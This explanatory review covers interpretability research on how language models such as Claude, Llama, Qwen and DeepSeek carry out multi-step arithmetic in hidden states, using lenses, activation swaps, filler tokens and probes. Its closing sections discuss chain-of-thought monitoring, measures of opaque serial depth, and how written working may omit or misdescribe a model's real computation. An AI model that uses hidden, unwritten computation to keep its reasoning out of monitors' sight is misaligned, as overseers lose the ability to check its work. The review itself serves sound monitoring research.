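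J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Here h is the state in layer ℓ, W is the model's output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model usually applies to its final state, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

The logit lens leaves out J(ℓ), so it treats every layer as if it stored information in the same form as the final layer. Suppose a state has only two entries, and the output matrix takes the score of "4" from the second. If a lower layer represents "4" with a value of 5 in the first entry, the state is (5, 0) and the logit lens gives "4" a score of 0. If the later layers typically pass 0.6 of the first entry on to the second, the Jacobian lens gives "4" a score of 0.6 × 5 = 3.

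Averaging over many texts helps separate what a state represents from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. In 3 + (6 − 2), strengthening the representation of 4 affects the score of 7, the final answer. In most other texts, a representation of 4 has nothing to do with 7, so this effect should largely cancel out, leaving the general tendency to output "4".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. This rules out the coincidences that complicated the count in Llama-3.2-3B, where an intermediate result could equal the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered more intermediates than the logit lens on all six kinds, and substantially more on the prompts about the order of operations. However, it only finds concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly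 noise in the first third of the network.

### Three results in order

The paper's main arithmetic example is "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes with 49. At the last token, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 were absent from the readings in roughly the first third of the network, then rose in the rankings together. Their rankings separated at about 71% of the depth. The 21 reached the top first, the 42 about 8% of the depth later, and the 49 only in the final layers.

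This is the order taught at school, and the depth is close to that at which intermediate results appeared in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B. Opus 4.5 could also have reached 42 without the 21, as 4 × 2 + 17 × 2, but then there would be no reason for 21 to appear first. The rank of 34, which is 17 × 2 with the brackets ignored, would again be a useful baseline.

Gurnee and colleagues report that activation patching identified the same depths as important for the calculation. This supports the timing, but to show that the model uses the 21, a patch must change the 21 and leave the copied 4 and 17 alone.

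### Exchanging one concept for another

For other tasks, the researchers made a more targeted change. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from the description to a spider, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else as it was:

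new state = h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the two directions, c the two amounts, and c′ the same amounts in reverse order. For example, a state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes one with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The exchange probably worked by changing the intermediate concept rather than by changing the answer directly through a trace of the answer 8 in the "spider" direction, because exchanging intermediate concepts took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than exchanging answers.

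This is good evidence that large models use unwritten steps, but it doesn't show at which token they use them. The researchers made the exchange at every token position, so the model might use "spider" at the last token or as early as "webs". In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the linking fact in a similar question worked only at the earlier position.

The evidence for numbers is mixed. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model prompts that apply a function to a country, month, animal or number word, then swapped that word's direction for another's. The swap produced the expected answer in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small whole numbers in some other way, or that the representation it calculates with may not match the direction the lens finds for the number's token. In either case, the 21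 in the lens could be a by-product of the calculation rather than the value the model multiplies by 2.

Exchanging numbers did work in a counting task. When the researchers asked for the length of a line of text, the model answered 46, and exchanging the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same exchange changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number. So the model can use an unwritten number in a further step, at least when that step is spelling.

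The team also removed the ten most active directions of this kind at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, reports that multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, while the model still wrote fluently and classified text about as well as before. On GSM8K word problems, the removal hurt direct answers considerably more than answers with a chain of thought, as we would expect if written steps replace some of the unwritten ones. But the removal may also have taken out numbers copied from the question, which the model has to keep in its states for longer when it answers directly.

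Sonnet 4.5 can calculate while writing unrelated text. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in higher layers, "seven".

### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens are text with no content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, placed between the question and the answer. A 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when dots replaced the chain of thought, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models were better at answering mathematics problems directly when the prompt contained filler or repeated the problem. He also found gains on questions that combine several facts. With the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, Google's Gemini 3 Pro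 answered 34% of three-fact questions correctly, up from 18%.

Filler and repetition may help in different ways. In the first copy of 3 + (6 − 2), the 3 can't attend to the bracket after it. In a second copy, every token can attend to the whole first copy. Filler dots after the question can also attend to all of it, but they don't repeat the numbers.

Neither method lets the model compute more steps in sequence, because later positions can read a dot's state only in higher layers. A written number is fed back in at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again. Filler only gives the model more positions to work in parallel.

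Brauer and colleagues measured the gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion and uses about 32 billion. The prompts included five solved examples with filler in them.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
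| The sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| The sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| A system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| An easier system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or the alphabet helped about equally on the first task, while scrambled sequences gave about ten points less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since those tokens can't attend to the question. Model size alone isn't enough, since the 480-billion-parameter Qwen 3 showed no gain on addition.

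### Reading the dots

The systems of equations are closest to mixed arithmetic, because the model has to calculate every intermediate result from numbers in the prompt. In one example, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The calculation goes through these values:

50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129

The prompt also defines variables that the answer doesn't need, so the model has to find the right ones by name.

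To recover the 79 from the filler, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every filler position in the upper half of the network. Some tokens, such as formatting marks, score highly in every example. To remove them, the team subtracted each token's average probability across examples and then added up what was left:

score of a token = sum over layers and filler positions of (its probability here − its average probability there)

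If "79" has a probability of 6% at some position and layer but averages 1% there across examples, it gains 0.05. A formatting mark whose probability there is always 20% gains nothing. The method needs no training or correct answers.

In DeepSeek V3, the value of the middle variable, here 79, was among the two highest-scoring numbers in 82.1% of 1,824 examples. For tasks that involve facts, the team also gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model and asked it what the first model was thinking about. This helped when the list contained clues such as element names, but added almost nothing here because the variable names are meaningless.

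The 82.1% covers only examples that the model answered correctly, and it doesn't show when the 79 appeared, because the method adds up the scores from all layers and positions. The plots by layer and position partly fill both gaps. For sums of two facts, they include examples that the model got wrong. In those examples, both facts were still readable but their sum was missing, so the model seems to have failed at the addition rather than at recalling the facts.

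The plots for the systems of equations also show that, without filler, all the values from 50 to 129 appeared at the answer position, with the earlier steps in lower layers. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote a chain of thought, each value appeared just before it was written. Brauer and colleagues conclude that work across filler looks more like an ordinary direct answer spread over more positions than like a written derivation.

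The plot without filler resembles the sequence of 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5, but it averages 500 examples instead of showing one. An average can't show that every step occurs in any single run, and DeepSeek V3 solved fewer than a third of these problems without filler. The choice of lens makes little difference. On sums of two facts, all three values appeared most clearly at the same positions and layers with a Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 as with the logit lens.

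### Does the answer depend on the filler?

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information in the filler tokens, as well as whether that information can be read from them. They took the attention heads' keys and values for the filler tokens from one run and put them into another, leaving the question and everything else unchanged.

For the systems of equations, they used 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different values of the middle variable. If bec were 40 in the other problem, cad would be 59 and the answer would be 89. A model that took cad only from the filler would now answer 89 instead of 129.

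The exchange changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs, but the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4%. That answer rose from 236th to 15th in the ranking of possible next tokens. The filler therefore carries information specific to the problem, and the answer partly depends on it. But the answer stayed the same in about two thirds of pairs, so the last token must often get enough information from elsewhere, such as directly from the question.

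The exchange also replaced everything else in the dots, which raises the familiar problem of copied inputs. If the dots held a copy of the 40, replacing that copy could have had the same effect as replacing a finished 59.

For sums of two facts, 12 of the 53 filler positions showed the first fact clearly in the logit lens. When the team replaced only these 12, the other problem's answer rose 65 places, compared with 70 places when they replaced all 53 and 12 places when they replaced the other 41. The lens thus seems to find the positions that matter. But a position that shows 74 may also hold the word "tungsten", and the lens found names of elements among the top tokens. The answer could depend on the name, with the model recalling the number again later.

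### Models trained to work without words

Filler tokens help models that weren't trained to use them, but other models are trained to do their working in hidden states instead of text. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied one such training method, CODI, in a three-layer transformer. The model learns both to write out its steps and to replace them with six "latent thoughts", which are vectors it feeds back to itself as its next inputs. Unlike a filler dot, a latent thought carries information from the top of the network back to the bottom, so it adds sequential steps to the computation.

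The task starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

The logit lens showed the intermediate result at all six latent thoughts. To test whether the model used it, Liang and Pan ran the problem with a wrong second input and put back states from the correct run. Doing this at the marker just before the thoughts restored the right answer in all cases, compared with about 80% at the first thought and up to about 70% at the second. At later thoughts it never restored the right answer, although the intermediate result was still readable there.

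The model handled the third input differently. When that input was the wrong one, restoring the latent thoughts had no effect, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer corrected every answer. The model works out the 5 early, reads the 4 directly from the question, and combines them at the answer position.

The restricted version of Llama-3-8B also fetches its last number directly, but it fetches all the others directly too, so no earlier position can hold a partial result. The difference may come from depth as well as training. Llama-3-8B has 15 layers left after its numbers reach the last token, while the CODI model has only three layers in total and can do further computation only by feeding its thoughts back through them.

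Training a model to use latent thoughts doesn't guarantee that it will use one for each step. Liang and Pan found both intermediate results when a problem had three steps, but they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results when it had four or more.

They attribute this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible values (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), so most of what came before no longer matters. A model can then do fairly well by starting late in the chain. If the divisor is prime, multiplying by any number that isn't a multiple of it keeps different remainders different, so this shortcut isn't available. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became harder to read or disappeared. The model's step-by-step pattern therefore depended on the numbers in the task as well as on its training.

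## Longer expressions, wrong answers and reliability

Models with far more layers than the CODI model can also run out of them if a calculation is long enough. If each step needs the result of the previous one, the steps must fit one above the other into the network. Nested brackets add such steps one at a time:

| Operations | Expression | Values from the inside out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 + (6 − 2) | 4, 7 |
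| 3 | 2 × (3 + (6 − 2)) | 4, 7, 14 |
| 4 | 20 − (2 × (3 + (6 − 2))) | 4, 7, 14, 6 |
| 5 | 5 × (20 − (2 × (3 + (6 − 2)))) | 4, 7, 14, 6, 30 |

In Qwen2.5-14B, the two differences in (X1 − X2) + (X3 − X4) appeared mainly at layer 33 and the final result from layer 36. Suppose every operation took three layers and the 4 appeared in layer 33. Then the 7 would appear in layer 36, the 14 in 39, the 6 in 42 and the 30 in 45. Another bracket would need layer 48, but the model's last layer is 47.

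A model doesn't have to work from the inside out, though. If x stands for the innermost bracket, the last expression in the table is

5 × (20 − 2 × (3 + x)) = 70 − 10x

Part of the network could work out the 70 and the 10 while another part computes x = 4, leaving only 70 − 40. In a longer expression, the network could merge neighbouring operations in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Merging eight operations takes three rounds, and merging sixteen takes four. The number of rounds grows with the number of brackets, but much more slowly.

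### A limit on direct answers

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, asked whether any method could evaluate arbitrarily long expressions in a fixed number of layers. To stop the numbers from growing, they use only remainders after division by a prime p. They also assume that the values inside the network have limited precision, with a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Their theorem can be put like this:

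If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, then for any prime p, any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is a length n at which every such transformer with L layers and a width of at most Q(n) gets some expression of up to n tokens wrong.

TC⁰ and NC¹ are classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them. A TC⁰ circuit has a fixed depth, but each gate can count over any number of inputs. An NC¹ circuit has gates with two inputs each, and its depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the number of merging rounds does. Earlier work had shown that transformers of this kind can solve only problems in TC⁰. Feng and colleagues proved that evaluating expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate them, the two classes would be the same. Most researchers believe the classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

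The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails. An 80-layer model might still handle every expression that anyone would ever type. A model could also be right on all but one expression of a given length without contradicting the theorem. And the theorem applies only to networks of limited width, because a network that grows fast enough with the input could in principle do everything in a few layers. So it can't explain why Llama-3-8B gets most two-operation expressions of the form A − B + C wrong.

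### How written steps get around it

With written steps, Feng and colleagues proved that five layers with five attention heads each are enough for expressions of any length, and the width doesn't have to grow. In their format, each step carries out one operation and copies the rest:

5 × (20 − (2 × (3 + (6 − 2)))) = 5 × (20 − (2 × (3 + 4))) = 5 × (20 − (2 × 7)) = …

When a model writes out the steps, it only has to find one operation at a time whose two numbers are known and calculate the result. Each written result goes back in at the first layer, so the length of the text, rather than the number of layers, limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that written steps give transformers an ability to compute in sequence that they otherwise lack.

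The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so Feng's team also tested whether training finds them. They trained small transformers on expressions with four, five and six operators, using a million expressions of each length. Models trained to write out the steps needed only three layers to reach near-perfect accuracy. Models trained to answer directly did much worse, even with five layers, and their accuracy fell as the expressions grew longer. A model trained to write out the steps for expressions with 1 to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

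These results agree with the theorem but don't test it, because expressions with four operators are short and the theorem is about lengths that grow without limit. Models trained on written steps learned from every token of the working, while the others learned only from the answer, so some of the gap may come from how much the models learned from each example rather than from depth.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

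Large models have far more layers than these small transformers, but they may not use the additional layers for extra steps. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. They changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, and much less when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on later tokens, although these layers mattered just as much for predicting the next token.

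They then calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. If harder problems needed more successive steps, the score should be higher for those problems. But it stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that need different numbers of facts.

To study arithmetic, Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one token and layer with an uninformative average and checked how much the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, every token of a sum mattered until about the middle of the network, and the tokens for later steps mattered no deeper into the network than the others. They conclude that the model doesn't build later results on earlier ones.

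The conclusion is too strong for direct answers. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the last token of this model collects all the numbers in layers 15 and 16 of 32. After that, replacing the state at a number can't change the answer, so this test can't distinguish whether the last token does the rest in one step or in five. The depth score also misses most of what happens at the last token just before the answer, because it counts only effects on later tokens. In the calculation with months, Llama-3.1-8B did form an interval at the last token and use it a few layers later.

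Their comparison of models is stronger evidence. They trained linear maps to predict the states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar work over more layers, so doubling the layers may not double the number of steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It adds that researchers still need better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

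### Training on short expressions, testing on longer ones

Li and colleagues also tested how well models could answer longer expressions without writing out the steps. They trained models on expressions with two and three operations and tested them on expressions with four to seven, in sets called D4 to D7. All values, including intermediate results, were between 0 and 9. The main figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than Qwen2.5-14B, which they had used to study mixed expressions.

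| Training | D4 | D5 | D6 | D7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| All parameters equally | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| Only the key parts, after Zhang and colleagues | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Weighted by causal effect | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

The last row is their own method, causal-effect-driven fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Normally the whole model has the same rate. Here each attention head and MLP layer gets its own, according to the score s that EAP-IG gives it:

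rate of a component = base rate × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

If the scores run from −1 to 3, a component with a score of 3 learns at the full rate, one with a score of 1 learns at half the rate, and one with a score of −1 doesn't learn at all. A component with no effect has a score of 0 and still learns at a quarter of the full rate.

The weighting also lowers the learning rate of nearly every component, which could itself help a model generalize. When Li and colleagues trained all parameters at a fifth of the usual rate, the results for D6 and D7 rose slightly, to 33% and 25%. Those are still well below the weighted method's results, so the lower rates probably aren't the whole explanation. A better control would keep the same set of rates but assign them to components at random.

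The weighted method beat full training in all four other models tested, but its lead on D7 was only 3 to 5 points, compared with 11 in the main table. At the lower learning rate, its lead on D7 in Qwen2.5-1.5B shrank to one point.

### Reasoning or memory?

Li and colleagues take the better results on longer expressions as a sign that the key components do arithmetic robustly instead of memorizing expressions. The test expressions are all longer than the ones used in this training, so the model can't have memorized them from it and must have learned something that transfers.

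But the model could still be using memorized parts. With values from 0 to 9, there are few small expressions to learn, and a model that has memorized the value of 3 + (6 − 2) could use that 7 when computing a longer expression. Whether that counts as reasoning depends partly on how the word is defined, since people also recall that 6 − 2 is 4. A model that recalls the parts but combines them reliably would still be using a general method to combine them.

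The accuracies show that it doesn't combine them reliably. From D4 to D7, each additional operation removes between 26% and 30% of the best-trained model's remaining accuracy. We would expect this if each operation carried roughly the same risk of error. If the model had a strict limit on the number of steps, accuracy would stay high up to some length and then collapse, although averaging over expressions of different shapes could hide the collapse.

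Guessing also raises scores more than usual, because there are only ten possible answers. One training run that failed completely still scored 11% to 12% on every set, so the untrained model's 15% on D7 is little better than chance. Some long expressions are also easier than they look, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, however many operations the brackets contain. Zeros and ones are common in multiplications because the results are small.

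The test sets also cover few kinds of expression. D4 has 1,600 examples, 100 for each of 16 forms. Expressions with four operations have 14 × 256 = 3,584 possible forms, counted the same way as the 32 forms with two operations, so the 86% may not hold for the other forms.

A stricter test would leave certain combinations out of training, such as every expression that subtracts a bracketed term, and test the model only on those. Researchers could also look for intermediate results inside the model before and after training. If training taught the model to calculate in steps, these results should become more common or more reliable, and changing one of them should change the answer to match.

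### How well models answer unfamiliar problems directly

Without special training, small models do poorly when a problem needs several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compares direct answers with step-by-step written solutions on GSM8K word problems and on Multistep Arithmetic, a set of longer expressions with brackets.

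| Model | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: written | Multistep Arithmetic: direct | Multistep Arithmetic: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 85% | 0.4% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 90% | 2% | 89% |

These models date from 2024, and larger models can do more in a single pass. Claude Opus 4.5 solved an expression with three operations directly, and some large models do better with filler tokens. A limit found in one model therefore may not apply to others.

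Accuracy on one kind of expression also does little to predict accuracy on another, even of the same length. Llama-3-8B, for example, has a gap in accuracy between A + B + C and A − B + C. A model's direct answers to short, common expressions are therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle new arrangements of brackets and signs. Anyone who wants to rely on direct answers has to test the forms they will use. For long expressions, it is safer to let the model write out the steps or to use a calculator.

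### The right digit behind a wrong answer

When a model gets a sum wrong, it may still contain some information about the right answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested this in Gemma 2 2B with sums of two three-digit numbers. The researchers trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. If the model is about to answer 652 + 185 with 737, the first probe should give 7 and the second 8.

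In the last layers, both kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time, although the model had answered only about half of the sums correctly. Even if the second probe was right on every sum the model answered correctly, it must also have been right on about 80% or more of the sums the model got wrong.

To check whether the probes for the sum were doing the addition themselves, the researchers used other probes to read the digits of the two numbers. These were right 88% to 100% of the time at layer 5, but the sum probes became accurate only in much deeper layers. If the sum probes had needed only the digits, they should have worked earlier.

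This is useful evidence, but a probe that can read each digit separately can't necessarily learn to add them from a few hundred examples. The deeper layers may rearrange the numbers in a way that makes addition easier for the probe. The researchers cautiously interpret the probes as refining partial and noisy information about the result. That fits the behavior of the heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B, which supported the correct answer only slightly less than usual when the model got a sum wrong.

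If the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake, so comparing them gives an error detector. The best detectors were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also 80% to 90% accurate on written steps in word problems that only need addition. Probes trained on bare sums remained over 80% accurate on these steps, so the information seems to have a similar form in both settings.

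Errors were much easier to detect than to fix. When asked to redo the steps that a detector had flagged, the model corrected at most 11% of its wrong steps, though it didn't make any correct steps wrong. It may be more useful to send flagged steps to a calculator than to ask the same model again.

### After a failed chain of thought

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had Llama 3.1 8B solve each GSM8K problem with written steps and saved its hidden states at every generated token. They then prompted it to answer each problem directly, replacing the state at the last token of the prompt with one of the saved states. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one replacement led to the right answer. These included all but six of the about 200 problems that the model had got wrong with written steps.

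The figure is less surprising given the number of attempts. A chain had about 180 tokens on average, and the team tried each token's state in every second layer, making nearly 3,000 attempts per problem. On average, roughly a quarter succeeded. As a control, they replaced the states that had worked with random vectors, and 20.7% of these attempts still gave the right answer. They don't report the share of problems for which at least one random vector worked, but it could be high too, since a typical problem had hundreds of successful attempts.

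After a replacement, the model could write up to 400 tokens, and it often wrote out its working despite the instruction to give only the answer.

| What the model wrote after the replacement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full working | 62.5% |
| Only equations | 51.8% |
| Partial working | 36.6% |
| Only the answer | 10.8% |

When the model gave only the answer, its success rate was barely higher than the 8.7% it reached without replacement. A saved state therefore seems to work mostly by getting the model to write steps. States from the first quarter of the chain succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% versus 22.0%), and states from verbs succeeded more often than those from numbers in the calculation. If the states mainly carried the solution, we would expect later states and those at the results to do best.

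The experiment shows that a failed chain usually contains a state from which a new attempt can succeed, but it doesn't show that the model already had the solution. Mehrafarin and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities by letting the model write 3,000 ordinary chains for each problem and counting how many problems had at least one correct chain.

Mehrafarin and Konstas later used the successful and unsuccessful states to build a direction for each question:

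direction = average of the successful states − ½ × average of the unsuccessful states

Before the model began its direct answer, the researchers turned the last state of the prompt to point in this direction. Across 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out the steps as usual. But the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the states into successful and unsuccessful ones. Neither a direction averaged over all the questions in a task nor one predicted from the question helped.

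These arithmetic answers weren't fully direct either. The model wrote 39 tokens on average for GSM8K and 55 for Multistep Arithmetic, instead of 179 and 140. Much of the usual chain of thought may therefore be unnecessary, but the model still needed to write some steps.

### A model's account of its own method

If a model were asked how it got 30 from 5 × (20 − (2 × (3 + (6 − 2)))), its explanation would probably describe working outwards from the innermost bracket. That description would be wrong if the network had used 70 − 10x, where x is the value of the innermost bracket, or a mixture of both methods. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 described the schoolbook method, although Claude had computed the sum along parallel paths.

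A correct explanation is no better as evidence of how the model reached its answer. A model that can solve the problem with written steps can produce a valid derivation afterwards, however it reached the answer. The derivation is useful for checking whether 30 is right, but it is a second calculation and may be right even when the first was wrong. Testing the explanation would require changing the internal value it describes and seeing whether the model's answer changes as it should if the explanation is true.

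### Written working as a record

Working that the model writes before its answer is better evidence of how it got the answer, because the answer can depend on it. In two-step equations, Qwen2.5-7B read the 5 it had just written instead of calculating it again. We can also expect this in long problems, because if a problem needs more successive steps than a model can do in one pass, the model has to write some of the intermediate results and read them back. A capable model can solve 3 + (6 − 2) without writing any steps, so any working it does write may not affect the answer.

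AI safety researchers are interested in this limit because they want to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much sequential computation a model can do without writing it out. It builds on a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which measures the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Feeding latent thoughts back into a network or repeating its layers lengthens this path, so the model can do more of the work without writing it out.

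Even when a model needs to write something, the text doesn't have to describe what it computes. Filler dots can improve answers even though they describe no steps. The text can also omit information the model has, as when Gemma wrote a wrong digit while a probe could still recover the right one. Checking every written line will catch arithmetic mistakes in the text, but it can't show that the model used each line or that it did no other computation.
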